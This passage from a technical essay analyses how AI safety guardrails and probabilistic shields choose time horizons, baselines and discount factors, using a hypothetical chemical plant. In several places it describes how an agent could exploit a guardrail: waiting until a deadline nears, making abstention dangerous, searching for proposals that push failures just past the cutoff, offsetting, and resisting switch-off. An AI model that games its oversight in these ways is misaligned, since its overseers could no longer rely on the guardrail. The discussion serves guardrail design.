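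Very short horizons distort the log-odds in the opposite direction. Kraemer (2009), in *Epidemiological Methods*, warns that odds ratios often become very large when researchers follow people only briefly, because the denominator is close to zero. If the whole 0.5% risk from the seal falls on the day of the restart, the log-odds rise by 6.8 over a one-day horizon, compared with 1.26 over a year. Clipping at ε = 0.001 reduces the one-day rise to 1.6.

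At very long horizons, clipping disables the rule. With ε = 0.001, the baseline probability reaches the upper limit of 99.9% after about 3,450 years. Beyond that horizon, no action can show a rise because the rule caps all probabilities at that limit, so the guardrail blocks nothing, not even the sabotage. With the cut in inspections, the probability reaches the limit sooner, after about 2,760 years. The rise is 1.39 at that point, then shrinks to zero as the baseline catches up.

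No designer would choose a horizon of 3,450 years, but a question about whether a release will *ever* kill someone has an even longer one. The baseline also approaches its limit much sooner for more common harms. If H were any injury at the plant, with a 50% chance each year, the baseline would pass 99.9% in ten years.

These limits depend on the background hazard being constant. If it falls by a tenth each year, total background risk never exceeds 1.98%. The excess risk from the worn seal then settles at 0.49 percentage points and the increase in log-odds at 0.23, so the guardrail can use a horizon of any length.

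A baseline stops a guardrail from blocking actions that change nothing. The guardrail still needs a horizon, because its verdict on any other action depends on it.

### Actions that are dangerous at first and protective later

Replacing the valve (Action E) adds a one-off risk of 0.3% but halves the yearly hazard to 0.1%. Over one year the log-odds rise by 0.69. To find the horizon at which the replacement breaks even, set the two survival probabilities equal:

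0.997 × 0.999^T = 0.998^T

T = ln(0.997) / ln(0.998 / 0.999) = 3.00 years.

For small risks one can simply divide the one-off risk by the yearly saving, which here gives 0.3 / 0.1 = 3.

| Horizon | Baseline | With the new valve | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.20% | 0.40% | +0.20 points |
| 3 years | 0.60% | 0.60% | 0 |
| 10 years | 1.98% | 1.29% | −0.69 points |
| 50 years | 9.5% | 5.2% | −4.4 points |

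Switching to another measure does not help, since the difference, the ratio and the log-odds all switch between indicating higher and lower risk where p₁ equals p₀. Only a longer horizon can show that the new valve is safer.

With a one-year horizon and α = 0.1, the guardrail blocks the replacement. If the agent proposes it again the following year, the comparison and the verdict are the same. Each refusal looks right over the next twelve months, but fifty years of refusals leave the plant with a 9.5% chance of a fatal release instead of 5.2%.

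Epidemiologists call this problem crossing survival curves. In a hypothetical example from Kraemer, 50% of one group and 30% of another eventually develop a disorder, but the cases in the second group tend to occur early. The curves cross at about time 18, so being in the second group counts as a risk factor in a study that ends before then and as a protective factor in one that ends later. Kraemer describes such crossings as unusual but not unknown, and criticises the common assumption that the curves will stay in the order seen in a short study.

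Surgery on a narrowed neck artery, for example, can itself cause a stroke, but it is meant to prevent later ones. *Comparative Effectiveness of Carotid Endarterectomy vs Initial Medical Therapy* (Keyhani, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) compared 2,712 US veterans who had the operation with 2,509 similar patients who at first received only drugs. None had recently had a stroke. The survival curves crossed, so the researchers reported the risk of stroke at a fixed horizon of five years. By then the patients who had surgery had fewer strokes, but the benefit was less than half of what older trials had found, and it was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for deaths from other causes.

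Those deaths matter because a patient who dies of something else in the second year has taken the risk of the operation and gained little from it. The benefit of replacing the valve similarly depends on how long the plant stays open. If the plant closes after two years, the replacement will have raised the probability of a fatal release by 0.10 points, and a guardrail with a fifty-year horizon would have wrongly counted the later benefit. The study also could not include deaths from the operation itself, so it probably overstates the benefit of surgery somewhat.

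### When doing nothing is dangerous

Whether the replacement is safer depends on the baseline hazard as well as the time horizon. The three-year break-even point is based on the old valve's hazard staying at 0.2% a year. If the old valve were failing and the true baseline hazard were 0.5% a year, the replacement would be safer from the first year.

The rule from Bengio and colleagues assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice and has no consequences. They acknowledge this limit and say that the threshold needs a separate analysis where abstaining is itself risky. They do not say how to find the conservative default that a guardrail on an agent's actions needs.

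Nuclear engineers have found that shutting down a reactor after safety equipment fails can be more dangerous than keeping it running during repairs. Operating rules typically require a shutdown if the operators cannot repair the equipment in time. But a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and the failed equipment may be what removes that heat. *Technical Specification Action Statements Requiring Shutdown* (Mankamo, Kim and Samanta, 1993) compared the two options for the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi, which has three cooling-water trains, or parallel sets of pumps and pipes.

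| Cooling-water trains failed | Rate of core damage if the reactor keeps running | Risk of shutting down, compared with running during an average repair |
|---|---|---|
| One | about 7 times normal | lower only if the repair takes longer than about 3 days |
| Two | about 160 times normal | about 2 times as high |
| Three | almost 10,000 times normal | about 3 times as high |

With one failed train, the better choice depends on how long the repair will take, so this case has a break-even point much like the valve's. The worst course is to attempt the repair, run out of time and then shut down, because that incurs both risks.

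Mankamo and colleagues also warn against relying on the comparison alone. Because shutting down is so risky after several failures, a rule based only on relative risk would give operators more time to repair two failed trains than one. Operators running out of time on a single repair would then have a reason to declare a second failure. A guardrail that compares actions with abstention has a similar weakness, because an agent that has made abstention dangerous can take larger risks without exceeding α.

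### Choosing what to compare with

Research on *impact regularisation* has examined these choices in more detail. This technique rewards an agent for its task and penalises it for how far it moves the world from a baseline. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that doing nothing is a reasonable baseline for a cleaning robot but not for a car on a motorway, where it probably leads to a crash. With this baseline, as *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) notes, an agent is not penalised for damage that would also have happened if it had done nothing. A better baseline for the car is to keep following the road, but it is hard to define an equivalent that works for every task.

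*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, rejects the simplest baseline, which is the state of the world when someone first switched the agent on. An agent with this baseline has a reason to interfere with changes it did not cause, such as those that happen every day in a chemical plant.

Most work therefore uses inaction as the baseline, counted either from the day the agent started or from the present. The choice between these can change the guardrail's decision. Suppose the agent has replaced the plant's valve, which lowered the yearly hazard from 0.2% to 0.1%, and now proposes fewer inspections, which would raise it to 0.15%. If the baseline is a plant where the agent never acted, the hazard would still be below 0.2%, so the guardrail allows the proposal. If the baseline is doing nothing from now on, the proposal raises the odds of a release over the next year by half, a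 log-odds rise of 0.41, so the guardrail blocks it at any α up to 0.41.

Counting from the present seems better here, because the earlier repair doesn't justify accepting a new danger. But the baseline then moves after every action, so an agent could cut inspections in many small steps that each stay below α. Bengio and colleagues use both starting points. They limit the risk that each release adds compared with abstaining now, and separately limit the risk that the whole deployment adds compared with abstaining throughout.

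In impact regularisation, counting from the start causes a further problem called *offsetting*. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. After collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to cancel that departure.

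*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes keeping this baseline and adding a reward for every state in which the vase is intact. Lindner and colleagues object that some tasks have no clear end state to reward, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its work has a reason to resist being switched off. A guardrail that only blocks actions is less likely to encourage offsetting, because it does not reward the agent for returning to the baseline.

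Some offsetting is useful, though. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it on the way out, or the wind may knock over a vase inside. If the penalty for opening the door is calculated as if the agent does nothing afterwards, it includes the broken vase even if the agent would have closed the door. Lindner and colleagues compare this to judging a jump without allowing the agent to plan its landing.

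The same assumption would make most repairs at the plant impossible. To replace the valve, the agent must first remove the old one. If the predictor assumes that nobody acts after that, the pipe stays open and a release is very likely, so the guardrail blocks the first step. The rule in *Safety from Honesty* avoids this problem. It holds the procedure for other queries fixed, but the answers can still depend on what has happened.

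Letting later actions respond also changes the verdict on the corroding liner. If there is an 80% chance that someone will inspect the liner and replace it before year 20, the one-off risk falls from 5% to 1%. The predictor has to estimate how likely the replacement is, rather than rely on the agent's promise alone.

People also respond when the guardrail blocks an action. Suppose that if the agent does not restart the line with the worn seal, a tired operator will restart it by hand, with a one-off risk of 0.8% instead of 0.5%. The agent's restart is safer than what would otherwise happen, so the guardrail allows it. The prediction is correct, but a guardrail that works this way will permit any harmful act that somebody else would otherwise do more carelessly. Designers who find this unacceptable can use a baseline in which the line stays off. The guardrail then blocks the agent's restart,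 and the operator restarts the line by hand at the higher risk of 0.8%.

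## Counting harm only up to a fixed time

A baseline removes the background risk from a guardrail's estimate but does not set a time horizon. The simplest way to set one is to count harm in full up to a fixed cutoff T and ignore any harm after it. Engineers who verify safety-critical machines already use such cutoffs, which their tools define exactly.

### Bounded questions in model checking

Probabilistic model checking computes the probability that a system will reach some condition. It uses a mathematical model that lists the system's possible states and the probability of moving from each state to each of the others in one step. *Probabilistic Model-Based Safety Analysis* (Güdemann and Ortmeier, 2010) applies this method to a small control unit with two sensors, a main processor, a backup processor and a monitor that switches between the processors. The hazard is that the unit delivers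 no output.

Their query language describes runs that never end. They write that over such a run, the probability of the hazard is always 1 if it can occur and 0 if it cannot. This is true of a machine that runs forever with a constant chance of failure, but not of one that eventually shuts down or whose chance of failure falls fast enough over time.

They therefore use the "bounded until" operator, φ U≤k ψ. This formula is true of a course of events if ψ becomes true within k steps and φ holds at every step before that. To find the probability of harm within k steps, they set φ to "true", which imposes no condition, and ask for

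P(true U≤k H).

A designer can also use φ to end the count early. If φ is "the company still owns the plant", a release after a sale does not count.

The horizon T is k times the length of one step. The control unit takes a step every 10 milliseconds, so an hour is 360,000 steps, and a failure rate of 0.01 per hour becomes about 0.000000028 per step.

The calculation runs backwards from the cutoff. Let x_k(s) be the probability of reaching a bad state within k steps from state s. With no steps left, x₀(s) is 1 if s is bad and 0 otherwise. For each further step, x_k(s) stays at 1 for a bad state, and for any other state it is

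x_k(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) × x_{k−1}(s′),

with the sum over possible next states. If a step at the chemical plant is a year, x₁ is 0.2% and x₂ is 0.2% + 99.8% × 0.2%, or 0.3996%. After ten rounds, the result is the familiar 1.98%. Where an agent can choose between actions, the calculation takes the lowest value over the actions in each round, which gives the risk under the safest possible behaviour.

Each extra step requires another round of computing. Even for this small unit, the one-hour query took about 140 seconds on a desktop processor of the time. At the same speed, a one-week query would take six and a half hours.

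### Shields that use a k-step risk

A *shield* is a guardrail for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compute the risk of each available action with a model checker. The risk v(a) is the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within the horizon if the agent takes action a and then behaves as safely as possible. If v* is the risk of the safest available action, the shield allows a when

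δ × v(a) ≤ v*.

At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, at δ = 0.5 it allows actions with up to twice the lowest risk, and at δ = 0 it allows all actions. The shield therefore limits the ratio of an action's risk to the risk of the safest available action, rather than to the risk of abstaining.

Jansen and colleagues give three reasons for a finite horizon. First, the probability of a violation over an infinite horizon is often 1. Second, their model is an approximation learned from data, and its errors accumulate as the horizon grows. Third, a short horizon makes the calculation feasible, because the model checker can leave out anything too far away to reach the agent within the horizon.

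They tested a ten-step shield on the arcade game PAC-MAN, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. The same simple learning agent trained for 300 games with the shield and 300 without it.

| Maze size | Ghosts | Average score without shield | Average score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
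| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

In a second test, a forklift had to deliver packages in a warehouse without colliding with other forklifts. It completed 16% of its runs with no shield, 31% with a shield at the two crossings nearest the exit, and 71% with a shield at eight crossings.

The shield helped in every maze, but the agent rarely or never won against three or four ghosts. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ahead ten steps is not enough to keep the agent from being encircled before it can finish. By the time encirclement is less than ten steps away, it may be too late to prevent. This is plausible, but they tried no other horizon, and the larger mazes also take longer to clear.

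The doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) defines the shield using the probability of avoiding harm for k steps, instead of the risk of harm. An action passes if this probability is at least λ times the highest available. This rule can be much more permissive than the risk-based one. If the safest action carries a 1% risk, the risk-based rule with δ = 0.9 allows risks up to 1.1%, while this rule with λ = 0.9 allows risks up to 10.9%.

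The survival test has an advantage at long horizons. For the worn seal (Action A), the survival probability is 0.995 times that of leaving the line off, whether the horizon is one year or five hundred, because the background hazard cancels out of the ratio. But neither test works with an infinite horizon at a plant with a constant hazard. Every action then has a risk of one and a survival probability of zero, so both shields allow everything, including sabotage.

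### When no action is safe enough

The shields of Jansen and Cano Córdoba always leave at least one action available, because they compare actions with the safest one. A shield with an absolute limit might block every action. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses an absolute limit with a fallback. Its shield allows an action if the agent can follow it with h steps with a total risk of at most 5%. If no action qualifies, the shield allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest.

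Suppose a cooling pump at the plant fails, and the agent can shut the line down at an 8% risk of harm, slow it at 8.5% or carry on at 20%. An absolute limit of 5% would block all three, although the plant has to do one of them. The fallback allows the agent to shut the line down or slow it. It treats doing nothing as one option among others, so it doesn't assume that doing nothing is safe.

The shield's model initially specifies which states can follow which, but not how likely each transition is. The shield is adaptive because it estimates a range for each probability from the agent's experience and updates the estimates every 1,000 episodes, or attempts at the task. A "robust" shield uses the worst case in each range, and an "optimistic" shield uses the best case. If the estimated risk of an action ranges from 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks the action and the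 optimistic one allows it.

Before the first update, the robust shield classifies nearly every action as too dangerous, so it mostly uses the fallback. In a simulated task of avoiding another aircraft, it still mostly used the fallback after many updates, and the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% limit. A fallback keeps the system running, but the stated limit no longer holds while the fallback is in use.

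The shield also evaluates each decision separately, without counting the risk already taken in earlier decisions. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points out that standard probabilistic shields therefore do not guarantee a limit on total risk.

Unlike Jansen and colleagues, Brorholt and colleagues varied the horizon, from 6 to 200 steps, with 100 training runs for each setting. The horizon mattered most in two of their five simulated environments. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. In "gravity", the agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in.

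| Horizon in steps | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

In gravity, each extension of the horizon increased safety somewhat and reduced reward somewhat. In crossroads, extending it from 6 steps to 75 changed nothing, but extending it to 100 removed the danger. The dangerous road carries some risk at every step, but most of it probably lies near the end. If the risk were constant, a total of 40.1% over 100 steps would mean exceeding the 5% limit after about ten steps.

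A designer who tested horizons of 6, 25 and 75 steps in crossroads would have concluded that the horizon does not matter. Such tests are informative only if the longest horizon is long enough to include the harm.

### Deadlines, moving horizons and episodes

"Within ten years" can refer to three different periods:

- A *deadline* is a fixed date, so the period that counts gets shorter as the date approaches.
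- A *moving horizon* starts again with each decision. An action next March counts until the March ten years later.
- An *episode horizon* lasts until the task is over, however long that takes.

The literature's terminology is confusing. In *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024) call the moving horizon "fixed" because its length stays the same, and the deadline "receding" because the remaining time shrinks.

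An episode horizon works well for tasks that leave nothing dangerous behind. The aircraft episodes end after 20 steps, when the other plane has passed, and all horizons of 25 steps or more gave identical results there. An episode horizon works badly for the plant, because the task of storing waste (Action B) ends when the last drum is in place, twenty years before the liner may fail. An agent that can decide when its task is finished also has some control over which harms count. A designer can combine an episode horizon with a time limit by using the bounded until operator and setting φ to "the task is still running".

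A moving horizon gives an action the same period whenever the agent proposes it. If it is very short, though, small risks can add up over many decisions that each look safe. Wang and colleagues address this for control systems such as vehicles, which must decide too quickly to simulate the distant future each time. They estimate a long-term safety probability F in advance, for example the chance of staying safe for the next T seconds, and then limit how fast each control action may reduce it. In a simple version of their condition, the expected change in F per unit of time must be at least

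−a × (F − (1 − ε)),

where ε is the tolerated risk and a is a positive constant. If ε is 2%, a is 0.5 and F is 99%, then F may fall by at most half a percentage point per unit of time. Once F reaches 98%, it may not fall any further on average.

Wang and colleagues prove that if F starts above 1 − ε and every action meets the condition, the expected value of F never drops below 1 − ε. The controller checks only an instant ahead, even when the harm horizon is long. The proof assumes an accurate model of how the system changes, which is easier to get for a car than for a chemical plant and the people who run it.

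### What three horizons do to the five actions

Suppose the plant's guardrail uses a moving horizon and blocks any action whose excess risk is 0.1 percentage points or more.

| Action | 1 year | 10 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, restart with a worn seal | +0.50, blocked | +0.49, blocked | +0.45, blocked |
| B, waste behind a corroding liner | 0, allowed | 0, allowed | +4.5, blocked |
| C, fewer inspections | +0.05, allowed | +0.49, blocked | +2.2, blocked |
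| D, stationery | 0, allowed | 0, allowed | 0, allowed |
| E, new valve | +0.20, blocked | −0.69, allowed | −4.4, allowed |

The liner adds no risk before year 20. Over fifty years, the baseline survival probability is 0.998^50, or 90.5%, and the liner multiplies it by 0.95, lowering it by 4.5 percentage points. Cutting inspections lowers the yearly survival probability from 0.998 to 0.9975, so the excess risk over T years is 0.998^T − 0.9975^T.

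If the plant stays open for decades, the one-year guardrail is wrong about three of the five actions. It allows the liner and the cut in inspections, and blocks the valve that would make the plant safer. The ten-year guardrail is wrong only about the liner, and the fifty-year guardrail is right about all five.

Small changes in the horizon usually leave the verdicts unchanged. As the horizon grows from one year, the guardrail begins to allow the valve at two years, to block the cut in inspections at three and to block the liner at twenty. The verdicts then stay the same until about eight centuries. A designer at this plant would therefore get the same verdicts from 40 years as from 60, provided that the predictor can forecast that far. Moving from 19 years to 20 does change a verdict, but she can only know that if somebody has asked how long the liner lasts.

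### Harm just past the edge

The liner's excess risk is zero at a 19-year horizon and 4.8 points at 20 years. Any fixed cutoff creates this kind of abrupt change, because it fully counts a death on the last day but ignores one a day later. If the horizon instead ends at random, with the same chance of ending each year, the abrupt change disappears and the cutoff becomes a form of discounting.

The cutoff also affects what the agent proposes. Suppose the horizon is ten years and the agent first proposes a cheap liner that may fail in year 9. The guardrail blocks it, so the agent tries slightly better liners until one passes, and the first to pass may fail in year 11. This can happen without the agent intending any harm, because it searches for the cheapest proposal the guardrail will allow, and postponing a failure is often cheaper than preventing it.

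A moving horizon does not let the guardrail catch the mistake later. Ten years after the agent stores the waste behind the original liner, year 20 falls within the horizon, and the probability of a fatal release in the following decade rises from 1.98% to 6.9%. But the waste is already there, so the 6.9% is now part of the baseline and applies whether or not the guardrail blocks the agent's next action.

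### Deadlines that make late actions look safe

If the guardrail counts harm only up to a fixed date, its decision depends on when the agent makes a proposal. Suppose the plant's guardrail counts harm only until ten years after it starts work. If the agent proposes to cut inspections on the first day, the excess risk is 0.49 points, and the guardrail blocks the proposal. With three years left, the excess risk is 0.15 points, and the guardrail still blocks the proposal. With two years left, the excess risk falls just below 0.1 points, and the guardrail lets the agent cut inspections permanently.

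In the final year, the guardrail decides as it would with a one-year horizon. It allows the liner and the cut in inspections, and it blocks the valve. An agent that wants to do something with slow effects only has to wait, and even if an agent has no such plan, its permanent changes pass more easily towards the end. A deadline makes sense when the danger itself ends on that date, for instance if the plant will close and a crew will remove all its waste. Otherwise, a moving horizon is better.

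### Agents that plan further ahead than the guardrail's horizon

The guardrail's horizon is separate from the agent's planning horizon, which is how far ahead the agent considers the results of its actions. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes an agent that runs indefinitely but plans only N steps ahead. At every step, it chooses the action that would be best if the world ended after N more steps, and takes that action in the real world.

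Holtman sees three benefits in this. The agent never starts a project whose rewards would come only after more than N steps, so its overseers have fewer possible schemes to look for. Mistakes in its goals about the distant future have no immediate effect on safety. And people could exploit its short-sightedness if it ever came into open conflict with them.

Suppose the agent at the plant plans 30 years ahead and its guardrail counts harm only in the first ten. The agent could then choose a plan in which a release in year 15 helps it towards a goal in year 25, and the guardrail would count none of that harm. This cannot happen if the agent's planning horizon, N, is no longer than the guardrail's horizon, T, because any harm the agent uses as a means must come before the goal it serves, and that goal falls within N steps.

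A short planning horizon does not protect against side effects, however. An agent that plans one year ahead will choose the corroding liner because it is cheap this year and the agent gives no weight to year 20. Shortening N removes a reason to cause delayed harm deliberately, but it also removes any reason to avoid causing it by accident. The guardrail still needs a long horizon, and may need it more when the agent's horizon is short. Holtman's N is also an explicit setting in a mathematical design, and an agent built on a language model has no comparable number for its designers to reduce.

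Holtman's paper also includes a safety interlock that stops the agent after a set number of steps, in case its overseers can no longer stop it themselves. This limits how long the agent acts, which is different from how far ahead it plans and how long harm is counted. If the interlock stops the agent in year 10, the liner can still fail in year 20.

### Counting the loss of control as harm

The main fix for a short horizon is to count people losing the ability to prevent harm as a harm in itself. In the case of a release, the counted harm then occurs when people lose their last chance to prevent it, which may be long before the release happens.

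Classical shields, which deal with certainty instead of probability, already work this way. Cano Córdoba describes them as games between an agent and its environment. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the agent can avoid harm forever, whatever the environment does, and the shield forbids any move out of it. In his example, one state is harmless in itself but lets the environment force harm later. His definition of a shield forbids a run through this state even if the environment happens not to force harm, whereas an earlier definition would have permitted it.

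This strict version would not work at the plant because a fatal release is always possible there, so the winning region is empty. The designers need a probability threshold and a second, longer horizon. They might call a state *lost* if, even with the best possible response, the probability of a fatal release within the next fifty years is at least 50%. The new harm event, H′, occurs if a release kills someone or the plant enters a lost state.

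Suppose the agent seals the waste store with concrete, so that nobody can reach the liner again. There is a 5% chance that the liner is bad and will corrode through in year 20. If it is, the loss of the plant becomes unavoidable on the day the concrete sets. Over one year, the probability of H′ is 1 − 0.998 × 0.95, or 5.2%, compared with 0.2% under the baseline. The excess risk is 5.0 points, so the guardrail blocks the action even with a one-year horizon.

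The new harm event helps less if people can still intervene. If a crew can reach the liner until year 15, the plant is not lost before then, so a ten-year guardrail still allows the action. If the crew can replace the liner up to the day it fails, the new harm event makes no difference. It also doesn't change the verdict on inspections, because people at the plant can restore them at any time. A one-year guardrail still blocks the valve, because the new harm event adds harms to the count but no benefits.

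The problem is that a possible rescue may still be unlikely. The designers could ask about the likely response instead of the best one, but the predictor would then have to forecast what people will do over the next twenty years, which the short horizon was meant to avoid.

The designers also have to decide what counts as a possible response. A crew could dig up the concrete at enormous expense, or evacuate everyone within reach of the fumes. A crew could replace a bad liner in time, but perhaps nobody would know it was bad. These choices, the 50% and the fifty years can all change the verdict, so the designers should state them as openly as they state T.

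The repair is most useful where the loss is easy to recognise. One of the harm events that Bengio and colleagues suggest is already a loss of this kind: an AI system weakens human oversight. Losing that oversight may hurt nobody at the time, but it removes the means of preventing later harm. A guardrail can count the loss without predicting what that harm will be.

### Ten thousand years or a million

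The United States government had to set an unusually long horizon for Yucca Mountain, a ridge in Nevada where it planned to bury highly radioactive waste. In 1992, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write a safety standard for the site consistent with the advice of the National Academy of Sciences.

The Academy's report, *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995), found no scientific basis for stopping the assessment at 10,000 years. The greatest risk to people might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years after burial, and the local geology was stable enough to support an assessment over about a million years. The Academy recommended measuring the peak risk, whenever it occurred within this period. It also acknowledged that choosing the period was partly a policy decision.

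The EPA chose 10,000 years anyway. Its 2001 standard limited the radiation dose to a person living near the site to 15 millirem a year, about a twentieth of what Americans receive from natural sources. The agency argued that forecasts over longer periods were too uncertain to decide whether the site complied, and that other rules for nuclear waste already used 10,000 years. The site's developers had to calculate the later peak dose, but no limit applied to it.

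Nevada and environmental groups sued, and in 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the 10,000-year cutoff because the law required it to be consistent with the Academy's advice and it was not. In 2005 the EPA proposed to keep the limit of 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years and allow 350 millirem from then until one million years. The final standard of 2008 lowered the later limit to 100 millirem.

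Both sides had a reasonable argument. The 10,000-year cutoff excluded the period in which the harm was most likely to peak, much as a ten-year horizon excludes the liner. But the EPA was right that forecasts become less certain further into the future, and it eventually extended the horizon and applied a looser limit to the distant part.

The standard could extend to a million years because it limits the dose in each year separately and does not add the doses together. The plant's cumulative probability of a fatal release, by contrast, would be practically 100% long before then. A guardrail could likewise limit the hazard that an action adds in any single year. With a limit of 0.1 points and a fifty-year horizon, it would block the worn seal and the liner and allow the stationery. But it would also allow the cut in inspections, which never adds more than 0.05 points in one year, and block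 the new valve, which adds 0.2 points in its first year.

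## Discounting later harm

A guardrail can give harm less weight the later it occurs, instead of ignoring all harm after a cutoff. With a *discount factor* γ (gamma) of 0.98 a year, harm in the second year counts 98% as much as harm in the first. Harm in the twentieth year counts 68% as much, and the weight keeps falling after that without ever reaching zero.

Let f_t be the probability that harm first occurs in year t. The discounted harm is

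D = Σ γ^(t−1) × f_t,

where the sum runs over all years from the first onwards, with no end date. This looks like a score rather than a probability, which would be awkward for a predictor that estimates how likely events are. In fact it is the probability of a true-or-false event.

### A horizon that ends at random

Suppose a lottery at the end of each year decides whether harm still counts. With probability γ the count goes on for another year, and otherwise it stops for good. Let N be the number of years that count. The first year always does, and year t counts only if the count has come through t − 1 draws, so

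P(N ≥ t) = γ^(t−1).

If the lottery has nothing to do with the plant, the probability that harm first occurs in year t and that year t still counts is f_t × γ^(t−1). Harm can occur for the first time in only one year, so these probabilities simply add up:

P(harm occurs before the count stops) = Σ γ^(t−1) × f_t = D.

The designers can therefore ask, "Will a toxic release kill someone before the count stops?" Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) give the same proof in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, but for a robot's chance of staying safe until a random stopping time rather than the chance of harm.

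The guardrail should not really draw a stopping date for each query. At γ = 0.98, the count would stop before year 20 in about a third of the draws, and an agent that wanted to use the corroding liner (Action B) could resubmit its proposal until it got a short horizon. The predictor should average over all the possible dates, which gives

D = Σ (1 − γ) × γ^(n−1) × P(H within n years).

Discounted harm is thus a weighted average of the answers for every fixed cutoff.

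Under a constant hazard h, harm occurs in the first year with probability h. Otherwise the count goes on with probability γ, and the plant is back where it started. So D = h + (1 − h) × γ × D, and solving for D gives

D = h / (1 − γ(1 − h)).

For the plant's baseline hazard of 0.2%, D is 1.0% at γ = 0.8 and 9.1% at γ = 0.98. D stays below one for every γ below one, so the predictor no longer returns the near-certainty that it gives for every action when the question is undated. But D depends heavily on γ. A guardrail with a 1% threshold on D would release the stationery order (Action D) at γ = 0.80 and block it at 0.81, so a discount does not remove the need for a baseline.

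The average number of years that count, called the *effective horizon*, is 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). It is five years at γ = 0.8 and fifty at γ = 0.98. In both cases, the baseline's discounted harm is close to its cumulative harm probability over the effective horizon.

The time horizon implied by a discount factor depends on the length of a step. Reinforcement learning often uses a factor of 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps. That is a century if each step is a year, but one second for a control unit that takes a step every 10 milliseconds. To keep the same horizon with shorter steps, the factor must be closer to one. For example, a yearly factor of 0.98 becomes a daily factor of 0.98^(1/365), or about 0.99994.

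### What two discount factors do to the five actions

Suppose the guardrail compares discounted harm with and without the action and blocks any action that adds 0.1 percentage points or more.

| Action | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| A, restart with a worn seal | +0.50, blocked | +0.45, blocked |
| B, waste behind a corroding liner | +0.07, allowed | +3.0, blocked |
| C, fewer inspections | +0.25, blocked | +2.0, blocked |
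| D, stationery | 0, allowed | 0, allowed |
| E, new valve | −0.20, allowed | −4.1, allowed |

Only the verdict on the liner differs. It changes at γ = 0.816, where the effective horizon is 5.4 years, even though the liner does not fail until year 20. The effective horizon is an average, and a large enough harm can still affect the verdict when it occurs much later.

How far in the future a risk can lie and still lead the guardrail to block an action therefore depends on the size of the risk. At γ = 0.8, the guardrail blocks an action with a one-off risk of 1% if the risk falls in year 11 or earlier. The last such year is 18 for a 5% risk and 21 for a 10% risk. This is a real improvement on a fixed cutoff, which ignores every later risk, however large. But even certain harm is allowed if it is distant enough. At the same γ, the guardrail would allow an action that was sure to kill someone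 in year 32.

The discount also gives an agent a reason to postpone harm whenever it would occur, not only near a cutoff. At γ = 0.8, each year of delay cuts the harm's weight by a fifth. The limit on added harm is still sharp, so an agent searching for the cheapest acceptable liner can find one that passes only because it would fail slightly later. A liner with a 5% chance of failing in year 18 does not pass, but one with the same chance of failing in year 19 does.

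### Why engineers discount

Many designers of learning systems use a discount to make the calculation converge on one answer, whatever they think about later harm. Without a discount, the equation for a constant hazard is D = h + (1 − h) × D. For a perfectly safe plant, h is zero and the equation becomes D = D, which any number satisfies. A learning program that repeatedly applied it to update its estimate could settle on any value. With a discount, the equation for the safe plant is D = γD, which only zero satisfies. Each update also reduces any error to at most γ times its previous size.

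Li and colleagues introduce their discount for this reason. Their system learns the discounted probability that a simulated robot stays safe, and when a proposed action would push that probability below a set level, the system substitutes a safer action. They prove that as γ approaches one, the discounted probability approaches the probability of staying safe forever. For a plant with a constant hazard, that probability is zero, so the limit does not help in choosing between actions.

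In three training runs with a simulated two-legged runner, the method almost never broke the speed limit, while two rival methods broke it more often. The test compared whole methods, so it does not show how much the discount contributed.

A discount also makes the best policy less sensitive to tiny errors. In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) study a discounted version of temporal logic, a formal language engineers use to write rules such as "always stay in a safe state". In ordinary temporal logic, a course of events either satisfies that rule or breaks it. With a discount factor λ, a course of events in which harm first occurs at step n scores 1 − λ^n, so later failures score higher.

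The example has two actions, which can be pictured as running one of two pumps. One pump is safe and the other has a tiny chance δ of failing at each step, but nobody knows which is which. Under the rule "never fail", the safe pump succeeds with probability one and the faulty pump eventually fails with probability one. Yet no fixed number of trials is enough to tell them apart, because δ might be too small for those trials to detect. Under the discounted rule, both pumps score almost the same when δ is small, so choosing the wrong one matters little. If δ is one in a million per year and γ is 0.98, the faulty pump's discounted harm is 0.005%.

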